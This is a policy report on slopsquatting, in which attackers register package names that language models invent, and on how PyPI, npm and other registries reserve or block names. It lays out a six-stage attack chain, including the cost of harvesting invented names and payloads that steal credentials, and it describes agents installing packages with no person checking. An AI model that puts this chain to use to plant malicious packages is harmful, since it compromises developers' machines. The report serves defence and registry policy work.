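# Should registries reserve the names that language models invent?

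## How an invented name becomes an attack, and what reserving it means

A package registry is a public service that stores software for other programmers to reuse. Each piece of software has a unique name. To install it, a programmer types a one-line command containing that name, and a program called a package manager downloads and installs whatever the registry holds under that name. Python programmers mostly use PyPI, and JavaScript programmers mostly use npm. In July 2026, PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

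Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many of these install commands, and some of the commands name packages that do not exist. If someone registers one of these names and puts harmful code under it, anyone who then runs a command containing that name installs the code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The policy question is whether registries, and the bodies that hand out other kinds of names such as web domains, should block the names that models repeatedly invent, before an attacker claims them.

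### First come, first served

Most names on PyPI and npm belong to a flat namespace, where anyone may claim any free name and the first claimant keeps it. A newcomer needs little more than an email address, and neither registry reviews a first upload, as Churilov points out. Millions of packages exist in large part because nobody at the registry has to decide who deserves a name.

According to PyPI's *Common questions*, deleting a project also releases its name to any other user, so a command that fetched one person's code last year may fetch a stranger's today. The package manager can't detect the change, because it sends the name to the registry and installs what comes back. The system works because the person who typed the name usually knew which package they meant.

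### Why models write names that do not exist

A language model without a search tool produces package names by predicting, fragment by fragment, which text is likely to come next, given the patterns in its training data. Only some of the predicted names belong to real packages, as Andrew Nesbitt, who runs the package index Ecosyste.ms, points out. Package names are easy to get wrong this way because they follow conventions. A typical name joins a well-known framework's name to a word for a task, so a new combination looks just like something a maintainer might have chosen.

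Models tend to invent package names when given rare tasks. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas describes how Mackenzie Jackson, a colleague at the security company Aikido, asked a model to help connect a JavaScript project to OrientDB, a database that few people use from that language. No obvious package existed for the job, but the model supplied package names anyway.

Different models often produce the same wrong name, which makes the mistake easier to exploit than if each model erred at random. Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. The first is shared training data. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, or by the name that appears in code, which in Python can differ from the name in the install command. Companies that train on similar public text then produce models that repeat the same confusion. The second is that models apply a naming convention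 too broadly. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which models treat as installable packages, although Ember ships them only inside its main package.

Models also invent names for agent skills, which are text files of instructions that an agent loads for a task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports 219 such names that at least two models produced independently. The five models in Churilov's test, released between October 2025 and March 2026, invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names they mentioned.

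### From a prompt to running code

One of Churilov's prompts asks for JavaScript code that monitors a program by exporting records of what it does and logging its errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, answered with code that loads two packages from OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project. The package `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` is real, but `@opentelemetry/auto` does not exist.

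The part before the slash is a scope, a section of npm that belongs to one owner. This one already holds 170 packages, and outsiders cannot publish in it, so the name is safe to print and an attack on it would fail at the moment of registration. To see how an attack works where nothing stands in the way, suppose that the scope had no owner. Churilov divides the chain into six stages:

1. The attacker puts ordinary programming questions to one or more models and notes which package names in the answers are missing from the registry. This is the only stage that costs money. Churilov's own run, with almost 200,000 answers from five models, cost about $1,160.
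2. The attacker registers `@opentelemetry/auto` and uploads a package with harmful code.
3. Some time later, a programmer who has never had any contact with the attacker asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
4. The model writes `@opentelemetry/auto` into its answer again.
5. The programmer runs `npm install @opentelemetry/auto`. Before stage 2 this command would have ended in a "not found" error. Now it succeeds.
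6. The attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine.

The error message at stage 5 is the only safeguard that exists by default. An invented name is harmless while no package is registered under it, because the install fails and the programmer looks for the right package. Once an attacker registers the name, the error no longer appears, and checking whether the name exists no longer reveals the mistake.

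The attack varies at stage 6. Durnas describes the usual design as a script that runs right after installation, collects any passwords and access keys it finds on the machine and sends them to the attacker. Some packages get past simple scanners by fetching their harmful code from another server during the install. Switching off install scripts doesn't stop every attack. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign of nearly 800 npm packages with plausible names, which infected machines as soon as a program imported one of them.

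This attack can work even when the victim copies the command exactly. Typosquatting, an older attack in which someone registers a likely misspelling of a popular package, relies on the victim making a typing mistake.

### When no person reads the name

In the chain above, a person stands between stages 4 and 5. That person may be absent when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks with its own tools. The agent writes the install command and runs it.

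Many coding agents show the user a command for approval before running it, but this protects only users who can spot a wrong name. Durnas gives the example of an agent that asks to install `unused-imports`, a malicious package that npm has since taken over. The real tool is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. To reject the request, the user would have to notice that a plausible name lacks its prefix, during a job they delegated to avoid such details. Users can also turn the approval step off, and automated build systems often never had one.

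Some people never see the invented name. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) makes this point about "vibe coding", in which the user describes the program they want and a model writes it. Such a user may never type or search for a package name.

Nesbitt's account of the change is arguably the clearest, and it best explains why registries are involved.

[Correction to the text above, to apply before printing. The last paragraph slips into the first person and refers to the report itself; delete it, and use the paragraph that follows this note instead. The marker for the skills study also wraps the wrong words; that sentence should begin: "*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), a study of invented names for agent skills (text files of instructions that an agent loads for a task), reports 219 names that at least two models produced independently."]

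According to Nesbitt, a programmer who types an import line vouches for the name by asserting that they know which package they want. When a model writes the line, nobody has made that assertion. First-come-first-served naming depends on it, which is why the problem affects registries.

### Two harmless demonstrations and a word

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, first described the attack in 2023 and returned to it in March 2024 at Lasso Security, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Lanyado asked four models tens of thousands of "how to" questions, and the answers included a Python package that did not exist, `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does offer a command-line tool, but it comes with a package with a similar name, `huggingface_hub`.

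Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name. Because automated scanners download every new package, Lanyado also uploaded a second one with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners. In three months, the first package received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado counts as authentic. The instructions for a research repository at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, included the command to install it.

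This number has been widely repeated, but it should be treated with some caution. The news item *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that nobody knows whether the downloads came from generated code. People who had heard of the tool could have guessed the command without a model's help, and readers of Alibaba's instructions got it from Alibaba. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people requested the name, but weaker evidence about why. Evidence that many people request a name may be enough for a registry deciding whether to block it.

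The attack got its name, "slopsquatting", a year later. In April 2025 Nesbitt and Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation were discussing registries' logs of failed requests. These logs would show which missing packages people try to install, and so which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker. Nesbitt said the practice needed a good name, and Larson suggested one that combined "AI slop" and "typosquatting". Nesbitt then spread the term in a post on the social network Mastodon. In that post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, a "bad actor" registers the name maliciously. The broader sense, which covers registering an invented name whatever the motive, is more useful here because a registry sees only that someone has claimed the name. Lanyado's package would have looked much like an attacker's on the day it was uploaded.

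The second demonstration involved agents. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, searched public code for commands that use `npx`, an npm tool that downloads a package and immediately runs it, and checked whether the packages existed. The missing name `react-codeshift`, apparently a blend of the real tools `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, appeared repeatedly. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), Eriksen traced it to one change to a code repository on 17 October 2025 that added 47 model-written agent skills. At least two of them included instructions for agents to run the missing package.

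Other people copied the repository, and about a hundred of the copies kept the file where it was. One user put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen claimed the name with a harmless package, 237 repositories contained the name, none of them prominent.

A new npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and mirrors on its first day and then none. This one got about 74 on its first day, then one to four a day. Eriksen thinks the later downloads came from agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but a person running the same command would also add to the count. The numbers are also much smaller than Lanyado's. The case is important because a model invented the name once and it then spread by copying, so a better model released in November 2025 would not have changed any of those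 files.

### The forms of reservation

Eriksen's claim effectively reserved the name by keeping it from attackers before anyone had abused it. Registries can do this in other ways, which differ in what the client (the program that requests the name) gets back.

| Form | Who applies it | What a client that requests the name receives |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited name | The registry's administrators | "Not found", as for a free name |
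| Placeholder package | Whoever claims the name: the registry, a researcher or a maintainer | An empty or harmless package |
| Security holding package | npm's staff | npm's own placeholder |
| Automatic rule against similar names | The registry's software, at the first upload | "Not found", because the refused package never appears |
| Owned scope | The registry grants it; the owner controls what goes in | "Not found", unless the owner has published that name |

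PyPI's best example of a prohibited name is `requirements.txt`. Python projects often list the packages they need in a file with that name, and users install them with `pip install -r requirements.txt`. When people forget the `-r`, pip looks for a package called `requirements.txt`. PyPI prohibits the name so that attackers can't use this mistake to deliver malware. It therefore already reserves a name against a predictable error, though one made by people rather than language models. A prohibited name looks available from outside, which can confuse honest publishers. In the forum thread *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, a programmer could not upload a project under a name that seemed available, and the other participants knew of no public way to check the list. One of them had written an interface for it, but the work had stalled.

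A placeholder package is visible and can include an explanation. When the party with a stake in the name publishes it, this is usually called defensive registration. The discussion *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry* includes a proposal for placeholders that state why the name is reserved and deliberately fail to install, so the client finds the name but gets an informative error instead of a package. One participant accepted this in general but wanted typosquats on the permanent blocklist.

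npm's security holding package usually comes after the harm. The text of npm's *security-holder* explains that the original package contained malicious code and that the placeholder protects users from then on. It therefore counts as reservation in the strict sense only where npm installs it before any abuse. The mechanism is a version with the number `0.0.1-security`, which npm marks as the latest, so that a client asking for no particular version installs it. In June 2026 a software bug did this to more than a dozen one-character packages that were not malicious, as Gooding (2026), in *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders*, reports. Their older versions remained available, and npm repaired the damage the same day.

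Automatic rules need no list of names. npm's *New Package Moniker rules* describes one that strips the punctuation from a new name and compares the result with existing packages. Because `react-native` exists, nobody can publish `reactnative`, and the software suggests using a scope instead. PyPI also refuses names that are too close to an existing project. Such rules could catch some invented names, since 54 of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are one character away from a registered package. Durnas therefore goes too far in arguing that the rules cannot help because invented names have nothing to be similar to. But npm's punctuation test would miss a changed letter, and it did not stop Eriksen from publishing `react-codeshift`.

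With owned scopes, nobody has to predict the invented name. Every npm user and organisation receives a scope that matches its account name, and according to npm's *scope*, "only you can add packages in your scope". That rule covers `@opentelemetry/auto` and any other name a model might put after the same prefix. Lanyado found similar barriers elsewhere. The registry for Microsoft's .NET platform reserves prefixes for companies such as Microsoft and Google. Go packages take their names from web addresses, so an attacker cannot publish an invented package under an existing user's address.

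A scope protects the names under it only if someone already owns the scope. If a model invents the scope as well, an attacker can open an account under that name and receive the scope with it. PyPI has no scopes, so invented Python names are in a flat namespace, where only the other forms of reservation apply.

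## How package registries have handled squatted names

Registries had trouble with squatted names long before language models began inventing package names. PyPI and npm wrote most of their present rules in 2017 and 2018, after attackers uploaded batches of malicious packages with misleading names to both. Those rules now determine who may reserve an invented name. Roughly, outsiders may not hold a name without using it, but registry staff may block any name they choose.

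### PyPI's written policy

PyPI's rules on names are in PEP 541, one of the Python Enhancement Proposals, the public documents in which Python's developers propose changes and record decisions. Before PEP 541, PyPI's maintainers settled disputes over names without written rules. Langa (2017) wrote in *PEP 541* that their decisions could look arbitrary to users, and that the maintainers found the work stressful because they might do harm by accident. A working group of the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, voted to adopt the policy in March 2018. Van Rossum (2018) recalled in *PEP 541* that the developers of mypy, a programming tool, had by then used the policy to recover its name from an old, inactive project whose owner never answered email.

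Under the policy, PyPI removes "invalid" projects, which include malware, spam and name squatting. The policy defines name squatting as a package that "has no functionality or is empty". This definition does not depend on the owner's motive, so it covers an empty package that a security researcher uploads to keep attackers away as well as one that an attacker uploads to hold a name for later. PyPI could have removed Lanyado's harmless `huggingface-cli` package on this ground.

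In *RFC 2*, the message introducing the second draft, Langa (2017) explained the decision not to soften the clause: "legitimizing certain forms of squatting is asking for trouble". Langa relied instead on the caution of the maintainers, who review every case users report, and was confident they would not take away a name registered the day before. A participant in the forum thread *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry* later drafted an exception for reserved names, but the policy on PyPI's *Name Retention* documentation page does not include one.

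A sentence just below the list of invalid projects is more relevant to invented names. It lets PyPI's maintainers "pre-emptively declare certain package names as unavailable for security reasons". Nick Coghlan, a Python core developer, had asked for such a provision in the mailing-list thread *RFC*. One particular module name prompted his request, but he wanted wording broad enough to cover names that PyPI treats as identical to existing ones or easily confused with them. The policy doesn't specify how to choose the names or how to get one off the list. PyPI could therefore prohibit a list of invented names without changing its policy.

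PyPI's maintainers have much less freedom once someone has claimed a name and published working code under it. PEP 541 lets them transfer a project only if it is abandoned, meaning that the owner can't be reached, has published nothing for twelve months and shows no activity on the project's home page. They must try to contact the owner at least three times, and they stop trying after six weeks. A newcomer who wants the name for a different project must also show that the new project already exists and is notable, that another name would not do, and that nobody is using the old package. If an attacker claims an invented name and adds one trivial working function, the package is neither empty nor malware, and PyPI has no ordinary ground for taking the name back as long as the owner answers email. The Python Software Foundation's Packaging Workgroup has the final say and may depart from these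 conditions, but it would have to make an exception for each name, whereas an administrator can block an unclaimed name with one database entry.

### How PyPI came to keep a list of prohibited names

That database dates from a 2017 attack. On 6 September, Slovakia's National Security Authority told Python's security team that PyPI was hosting malicious packages. According to Python's incident report (2017), the administrators removed all eleven within 70 minutes of hearing about them, but the packages had been online for three months. Each one sent the user's login name and machine name to a server. It also installed the module the user expected, which made the attack hard to notice.

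Some of the eleven names were misspellings. Others, such as `urllib` and `xml`, were the exact names of modules in Python's standard library, which comes with Python. Nobody needs to install these modules, so their names were unclaimed on PyPI, and a beginner who tried to install one got the attacker's package. Invented names create a similar situation, because the user correctly types a plausible name that the registry never held.

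Before the attack, PyPI's administrators could block a name by registering it themselves or by adding it to a list in PyPI's source code. The list seems to have been very short, since jonemo (2017), a programmer new to the code, found only `requirements.txt` and one misspelling of it. After the attack, the administrators moved the list into a database they can edit through PyPI's admin pages, and they set the server to refuse standard-library names automatically. Anyone who tries to upload a package under a prohibited name now gets an error message with the reason, that the name is prohibited.

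Python's incident report also includes a rare measurement of how often people request names like these. In September 2017 two programmers, Benjamin Bach and Hanno Böck, registered package names on PyPI to keep attackers from using them, and their packages reported each installation. Over four days they counted about 7,500 attempts to install standard-library modules, or about 0.006 percent of PyPI's downloads in that time. The mistake was rare, but an attacker holding the same names could have run code about 7,500 times. Six months later, PyPI had itself taken over the job of keeping these names from attackers, and it adopted PEP 541, under which packages that only hold a name can be removed.

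Standard library names are easy to reserve because there is a published list of modules. Even so, jonemo pointed out that module names change between versions of Python, and that other implementations of the language have modules of their own. According to its help page, PyPI blocks module names from every major version from 2.5 to the present, including modules that Python has since dropped. This can also block honest publishers. Matěj, in *Allow nntplib on PyPI*, wanted to keep the module `nntplib` alive as a separate package after its removal from the standard library, but PyPI refused the upload because of the name. Another participant suggested emailing the administrators, who can lift the block. No such list exists for names that language models invent, since those names depend on which models people use and what they ask.

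PyPI also blocks names by comparing them with existing ones. It first normalises each name by ignoring capitalisation and treating hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character. A stricter comparison, which PyPI's developers call ultranormalisation, removes this punctuation and treats look-alike characters, such as the letter l and the digit 1, as equal. Because the web framework `flask` exists, nobody can register `f1ask`. A rule of this kind blocked the publisher of a small search utility, who reported in the forum thread *PyPI* that the name `multisearch` was rejected as too similar to an existing project. The error message didn't identify that project. The comparison needs no human judgement, but it can't catch an invented name that combines a familiar prefix with a new word.

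A name may also be unavailable because another user has registered it without publishing anything. In the forum thread on *PEP 752*, a member of an Apache open-source project said the name the project wanted was unavailable, although PyPI showed no project there. The team concluded that an unknown person had registered it. An existence check would have returned "not found", even though nobody else could claim the name and the unknown owner could publish a package under it at any time.

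### The 1,525 empty projects of 2025

In the summer of 2025, PyPI's squatting rule had its largest known test involving a language model. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes the campaign, which began with one account on 9 June. Somebody created 46 more accounts in three hours on 11 June, and another 207 in four hours on 24 June. All of them used inbox.ru email addresses. According to PyPI's daily table, the accounts began publishing projects on 26 June, added 740 on 30 June, and reached a total of 1,525 by 11 July.

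The projects contained no code. PyPI's administrators first heard of them on 8 July, when a user reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended installing a project that did not exist. The user described this as slopsquatting. By then the campaign had gone unnoticed for almost two weeks, and 1,497 of the projects were online. Another 28 appeared on 10 and 11 July.

PyPI removed all the projects, disabled the accounts and stopped accepting inbox.ru addresses, whether for new accounts or as additional addresses on existing ones. It said it hoped to lift the ban once it had more confidence in the provider. It advised users to verify a project's name before installing it, and not to copy a name from an AI model or a stranger on the internet.

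There is little evidence that this was a mass registration of names that models invent, since only one user connected one name with a model. PyPI thought that the names might instead come from the commands of popular projects, since the command that starts a Python program need not match the name of its package. Lanyado's `huggingface-cli` was such a command. Both explanations could be true, because a model trained on many examples of a command may well offer it as a package name. The campaign did no known harm, but PyPI suspected that it was a rehearsal for a later attack.

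The episode shows how PyPI's rules work against a squatter who uploads nothing. The administrators didn't have to prove what the accounts were for, because an empty package is invalid whatever its purpose. But they acted only after a user complained. They announced measures against projects, accounts and email addresses, but did not say they had prohibited the 1,525 names. If PyPI left the names available, the same person could register them again using another email provider.

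### npm's rules on similar names, disputes and deleted packages

npm had its own attack in the same summer as PyPI's first. On 19 July 2017 a user called hacktask published a set of packages with names close to popular ones. The most successful was `crossenv`, which imitated `cross-env`, a tool for handling environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys). The imitation sent those settings to a server. After a user raised the alarm on 1 August, npm removed about 40 packages.

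In the twelve days before that, `crossenv` had 679 downloads. npm attributed most of them to mirrors, which automatically copy every version of every package, and estimated that at most 50 people had really installed it. npm also banned hacktask's email address, which it called "a necessary gesture" but not a sufficient one. It acknowledged that no scanner can decide for every package whether the code is malicious, so it started to consider restrictions on names as well.

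For some months npm's staff used an internal tool to find new packages with names similar to existing ones, reviewed the results by hand and intervened in a few cases. On 26 December 2017 npm announced the automatic rule that compares names with the punctuation removed. This rule would have stopped `crossenv` but not another of hacktask's packages, which had 196 downloads, because its name left a letter out of `mongoose`, the name of a database library.

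The rule continued a practice of adding restrictions gradually and applying them only to new names. For example, npm once allowed capital letters, so `JSONStream` and `jsonstream` could be two different packages. It later stopped accepting capitals in new names but left both packages in place because people were using them. A block on invented names would probably have to work the same way, so it would not affect names that somebody already holds.

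npm now claims to do more than compare punctuation. In npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, the registry states that it can detect typosquatting and block the packages concerned. The same page admits that npm can't detect dependency confusion, an attack in which somebody publishes a package under the name of a company's private package, in the hope that the company's computers will fetch the public one. npm recommends scopes against this. Many invented names present the same difficulty as private ones, because the registry has nothing of its own to compare them with.

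npm's *Dispute Resolution* forbids publishing a package or registering an account name just to reserve it for future use. npm counts a package as squatted if it "has no genuine function". This test resembles PyPI's, and neither makes an exception for defensive registration. npm does not look for squatted packages, so somebody has to complain, and a complaint that the owner has been inactive is not enough. npm may refuse even a justified claim if handing over the name would endanger other users' software, which could happen if many programs still install the old package.

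npm treats scopes differently. It is "extremely unlikely" to transfer a user name and its scope, because many people have accounts without ever publishing. It considers an organisation squatted if it publishes no packages within a reasonable time, unless the organisation is paid, because paid organisations may have private packages. A squatting complaint is therefore unlikely to succeed against an attacker who registers a scope that a model invented. The complainant would need evidence of malware or trademark infringement.

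npm describes some of its security holding packages as provisional. On *Security holding package*, the page for one of hacktask's old names, npm says it is keeping the name "but loosely, and we'll probably give it to you if you want it". An honest publisher only has to write to npm's support staff, though somebody there must read the request and judge whether the person asking is honest. This is about the mildest form of reservation in use at any large registry, and it suggests that a block can be useful without being permanent.

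npm learned how quickly people claim freed names on 6 January 2018. A spammer had copied the description of a legitimate package, npm's spam filter linked the two, and an employee deleted the legitimate publisher's account with all 102 packages. As npm's *Incident report* (2018) tells it, the employee noticed within a minute. Most of the packages were back after about an hour and a half, but by then other users had published packages under eleven of the names, and npm took more than three hours in all to restore those. Ten of the new packages contained exact copies of the deleted code and one contained text from the Bible, so nobody was harmed. An attacker could have used the same gap to reach every program that depended on those packages.

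npm had put placeholders on packages it deleted at a user's request, but had no policy of doing so for packages it deleted as spam. It then barred everyone except its own staff and the original publisher from reusing a deleted name for 24 hours. This reservation requires no list of names and no judgement about them. It is also easier to justify than blocking an invented name, because a deleted package had a rightful owner and known users.

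### crates.io and RubyGems

The registry for the programming language Rust, crates.io, long refused to have a rule against squatting. The Rust Blog's *Update on the October 15, 2018 incident on crates.io* (2018) gives its reasons, which date from 2014. One was that any mechanical test would fail, because squatters would add random content if the registry required content, and regular updates if it required updates. Another was that judging each case individually would lead to "bad mistakes and regular controversies". Rust's developers therefore chose to give each name to whoever claimed it first.

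The crates.io team gave up its earlier approach to squatted names in 2023, when squatting had reached what Rust's *crates io policy update* calls "unsustainable levels". The policy that took effect that November bans packages that exist only to reserve a name for a prolonged period, without genuine functionality, purpose or development. Bieniek (2023), in *crates.io Policy Update RFC*, said people may still reserve names to a certain degree if they have a good reason. The team would have to decide whether keeping an invented name from attackers is a good reason. It relies on users to report violations and doesn't monitor the registry for them. It usually lets the owner explain before it acts, but it can delete the packages without notice in a large squatting attack. In the forum thread *Absurd find on crates.io*, a programmer who had reported several squatters praised the team for responding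 quickly, but was surprised that one user had held a popular project's name for so long.

Since November 2023 the registry has also run automatic checks for typosquatting. According to Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, a developer had begun experimenting with them that August because in a flat namespace one missing letter can lead to a different package. Inside Rust (2024) reports that people published 6,799 new packages in the first ten weeks and that the checks flagged 106 of them, of which only two turned out to be malicious or squatting. If the registry had refused all 106 names, it would have turned away about fifty honest publishers for each bad one. The checks send their results to people instead, so the false alarms took some of the team's time but didn't affect the publishers.

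RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, had no formal written policy on squatted names until 2025. According to Ruby Central's *Introducing New Policies to Support the Growth of RubyGems*, the new rules followed a trademark complaint that staff realised they had no documented way to handle. They took much of the text from crates.io but changed the clause on squatting. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans packages that exist only to reserve a name, but accepts that "sometimes there are security reasons for name squatting". Publishers can explain such reasons in the package's description.

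This is the most permissive written policy toward defensive registration at the large registries. A researcher who finds that models keep inventing the same Ruby package name can hold that name openly. An attacker could write the same note, though, and the policy does not state how staff would tell the two apart. gem.coop's *name disputes policy* (2026), from another server for Ruby packages, is stricter. It forbids publishing a package just to reserve its name for future use, and it allows the server's operators to remove such a package without notice.

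### Prefixes and verified namespaces

Some registries avoid much of this by deciding who owns a group of names instead of judging each name separately. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, introduced reserved prefixes in October 2017. Users had complained that they could not tell who had really published a package, according to Microsoft's *Package identity and trust* (2017). Once an owner has reserved `Microsoft.*`, for example, only that owner can publish new packages whose names start with `Microsoft.`

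A package owner reserves a prefix by writing to the NuGet team. The criteria in Microsoft's *Package ID prefix reservation* include whether the prefix clearly identifies the applicant and whether leaving it unreserved would cause confusion or harm. The team advises against prefixes shorter than four characters and against common words, which shouldn't belong to any one organisation. When it grants a prefix, other people's existing packages remain, and their owners can still update them. The prefix owner may also make it public, which lets others publish under it, though only the owner's packages carry a mark of origin. Careful users can then see who published a package, but an attacker can still claim an invented name under the public prefix.

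Maven Central, the main registry for Java, goes further and requires every package to be in a namespace its publisher has registered. Sonatype, which runs the registry, explains in *Register a Namespace* that whoever controls the web domain example.com can have the namespace `com.example`. The publisher proves control by adding a code from Sonatype to the domain's public records. A publisher without a domain can instead use an account at a code-hosting service such as GitHub.

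Sonatype's *Why are namespaces tied to DNS (or repository hosts)?* explains that the team has limited time and would spend much of it on impersonation complaints without these checks. The team therefore lets the domain system determine who owns a name. This also protects invented package names well, as long as the namespace in front of them is real and its owner keeps control of the domain. But if a model invents a namespace that matches an unregistered domain, an attacker can buy the domain and pass the check. Protection then depends on the organizations that issue domain names.

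PyPI may eventually get a system like NuGet's. *PEP 752* (Lev, 2024), which is modelled on NuGet's approach, proposes letting organisations reserve prefixes for packages they upload later, and its companion, *PEP 755* (Lev, 2024), sets out how PyPI would grant them. In the forum thread on *PEP 752*, the person then responsible for judging the proposal disclosed that they worked with Lev at the software company Datadog and had suggested the NuGet approach. Dustin Ingram has since taken over that role.

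The proposal has moved slowly. One critic in the thread on *PEP 752* objected that it would place companies above volunteers and give PyPI's administrators more work. In August 2025 Lev posted a revision under the username ofek (2025), and a reviewer asked for it to state clearly that each registry sets its own policy for granting prefixes. PEP 752 was still a draft in June 2026, and PEP 755 was still a draft in September. Python's developers have approved a new Packaging Council, with elections due in the autumn of 2026, according to the *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* (2026). The council may change who settles such questions.

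If PyPI adopted prefix reservation, a project such as OpenTelemetry could reserve `opentelemetry-` and block every invented name that starts with it. But many invented names begin with a generic word, or with the name of a project that would never apply for a prefix. PyPI would still need its list of prohibited names for these.

### The rules as of late 2026

As of late 2026, none of these six registries has published a policy on names that language models invent. PyPI has come closest, since its administrators have reviewed one researcher's list of such names, but its written rules treat them like any other available name. The table lists the rules that currently apply.

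| Registry | Who may claim a name | Names blocked in advance | Who decides | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Anyone with a verified email address | Standard-library names, names too similar to existing projects, and the administrators' list | The administrators, with the Packaging Workgroup as final authority | Email the administrators about a blocked name, or open a support issue to request a transfer |
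| npm | Anyone with an account; inside a scope, only its owner | Names that differ from existing ones only in punctuation, detected typosquats, names under a holding package, and deleted names for 24 hours | npm's staff | Open a support ticket, or use GitHub's form for trademark complaints |
| crates.io | Anyone, first come, first served | No general provision in the policy; software flags likely typosquats | The crates.io team, or the Rust Foundation on legal questions | Contact the owner, then the team; deletions are final |
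| RubyGems | Anyone, first come, first served | No general provision in the policy | The RubyGems.org team, or Ruby Central on legal questions | Contact the owner, then the team, which may mediate |
| NuGet | Anyone, outside reserved prefixes | All new names under a reserved prefix, unless its owner has made it public | The NuGet.org team | Email NuGet support to dispute a prefix |
| Maven Central | Whoever controls the matching domain or code-hosting account | All names in a namespace that the publisher has not verified | Sonatype, relying on domain records and code-hosting accounts | Email Central Support |

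## The case for reserving invented names

The argument that PyPI should use its power to prohibit invented names in advance comes partly from the Python developers who discussed the power in 2017, partly from measurements like Churilov's, and partly from two volunteers who started occupying names themselves in May 2026.

### The argument in six steps

1. Some invented names recur across users and models. All five models in Churilov's test produced the same 104 names, so an attacker who manages to claim one of them can reach people whichever of the five they use. This is a factual claim. Anyone can test it by putting the same questions to the models again.
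2. Claiming a name costs an attacker almost nothing. Registration is free, and the attacker can repeat it for as many names as the registry tolerates. This is also a matter of fact.
3. Nearly every client gets its packages from the registry or from a copy of it. That holds whether a person, a build system or an agent runs the command, and a package that the registry refuses never reaches the copies. How clients fetch packages is a fact. That the registry ought to act because it is in a position to do so is a judgement.
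4. One prohibition protects the users of every model. A company that trains a better model helps only the people who switch to it. Others go on using old models, including ones they have downloaded and run on their own machines, which nobody will ever correct. A prohibition also covers text that a model wrote long ago, such as the skill files that spread `react-codeshift`. This is a factual claim and, within one registry, close to true by definition. PyPI's prohibitions do nothing on npm.
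5. Agents and new programmers will not check what they install. To spot an attacker's package, they would have to look at who published it and when. This is a prediction that an experimenter could test by giving agents tasks and recording what they look up before each install. Park, in *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, compared coding agents on a related point, how often they invent names. Whether a registry owes protection to people who could have checked is a judgement.
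6. Registries should therefore refuse the recurring names before anyone claims them. This is a judgement too. It weighs a harm that may never come against a small but certain cost to honest publishers, and it gives registry staff work that other people's products created.

The best reply to someone who accepts the first five steps but would still wait for an actual attack is that needlessly prohibiting a name is easier to undo than wrongly leaving it free. An administrator can delete a needless prohibition as soon as an honest publisher asks for the name. But if an attacker publishes working code under a free name, PyPI can hardly take the name back until the code does harm, and by then some users may have installed it. Attackers can also move quickly. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that people who register web domains for attacks often act faster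 than any feasible defence.

PyPI currently leaves most suspicious-looking projects alone until there is a clear signal of abuse. In the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, users had been reporting packages whose names looked like misspellings of famous ones, and someone who handles such reports at PyPI asked them to stop reporting these as malware. This person said they judge projects by what they are now, "not what they may become", and added that any name is just a series of characters and nobody at PyPI can foresee what its owner will do.

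That seems right for an ordinary misspelling, since there are countless possible ones and most will never matter. It is less convincing for a name that five models invent, because PyPI can know in advance that people and agents will request it, although it can't know whether an attacker will claim it.

### The argument of 2017

On 14 January 2017, in the mailing-list thread *RFC*, Nick Coghlan argued for the power to reserve names in advance, citing something PyPI had already done. The Python module `pkg_resources` has no package of its own and comes inside a larger one called `setuptools`. A programmer who sees the module's name in someone's code and guesses the install command will type `pip install pkg_resources`. Donald Stufft, one of the two people who then kept PyPI running, had taken the name so that this command would end in an error "rather than silently installing the wrong thing".

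Coghlan also said PyPI should release the name if the `setuptools` developers turned the module into a separate package, or if their lead maintainer approved a small package under that name that simply installed `setuptools`. The people with the best claim to the name could therefore end the reservation.

Another participant, M.-A. Lemburg, wanted trademark owners to be able to reserve names as well. Coghlan proposed letting PyPI's maintainers reserve names for security reasons, and Langa added this to the second draft about twelve hours later.

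Some invented names probably arise from the same confusion, as Churilov suggests. Coghlan's reasoning applies to those almost unchanged, because the mistake is predictable and an error message is the right response. But `pkg_resources` had an obvious rightful owner, and nobody else had a good reason to want it. When a model instead builds a name from a framework and a task, an honest developer may later want that same name for a real package.

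An idea from June 2017 comes even closer to the present proposal. PyPI would automatically collect the nonexistent names that clients regularly request, and refuse to register them without approval from the administrators or the Python Software Foundation. Coghlan (2017), in *Malicious packages on PyPI*, called this a "common 404" blacklist, after the code that a web server returns when it can't find something. PyPI could compile such a list without knowing why people request the missing names, so it would have covered typing mistakes and module names in 2017, and would now cover names that language models invent, if enough people requested them.

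Richard Jones, another participant, liked the idea but pointed out that PyPI already had a backlog of 117 open issues and 219 open support tickets. Coghlan agreed that the system would have to be almost entirely automatic, and he expected extra requests from people who wanted particular names even then. In the meantime, he was content for the official answer to be that nobody had worked out how to do this sustainably with volunteers. Neither objected to the principle, but the shortage of staff stopped them, which is why the length of the list matters so much to the case today.

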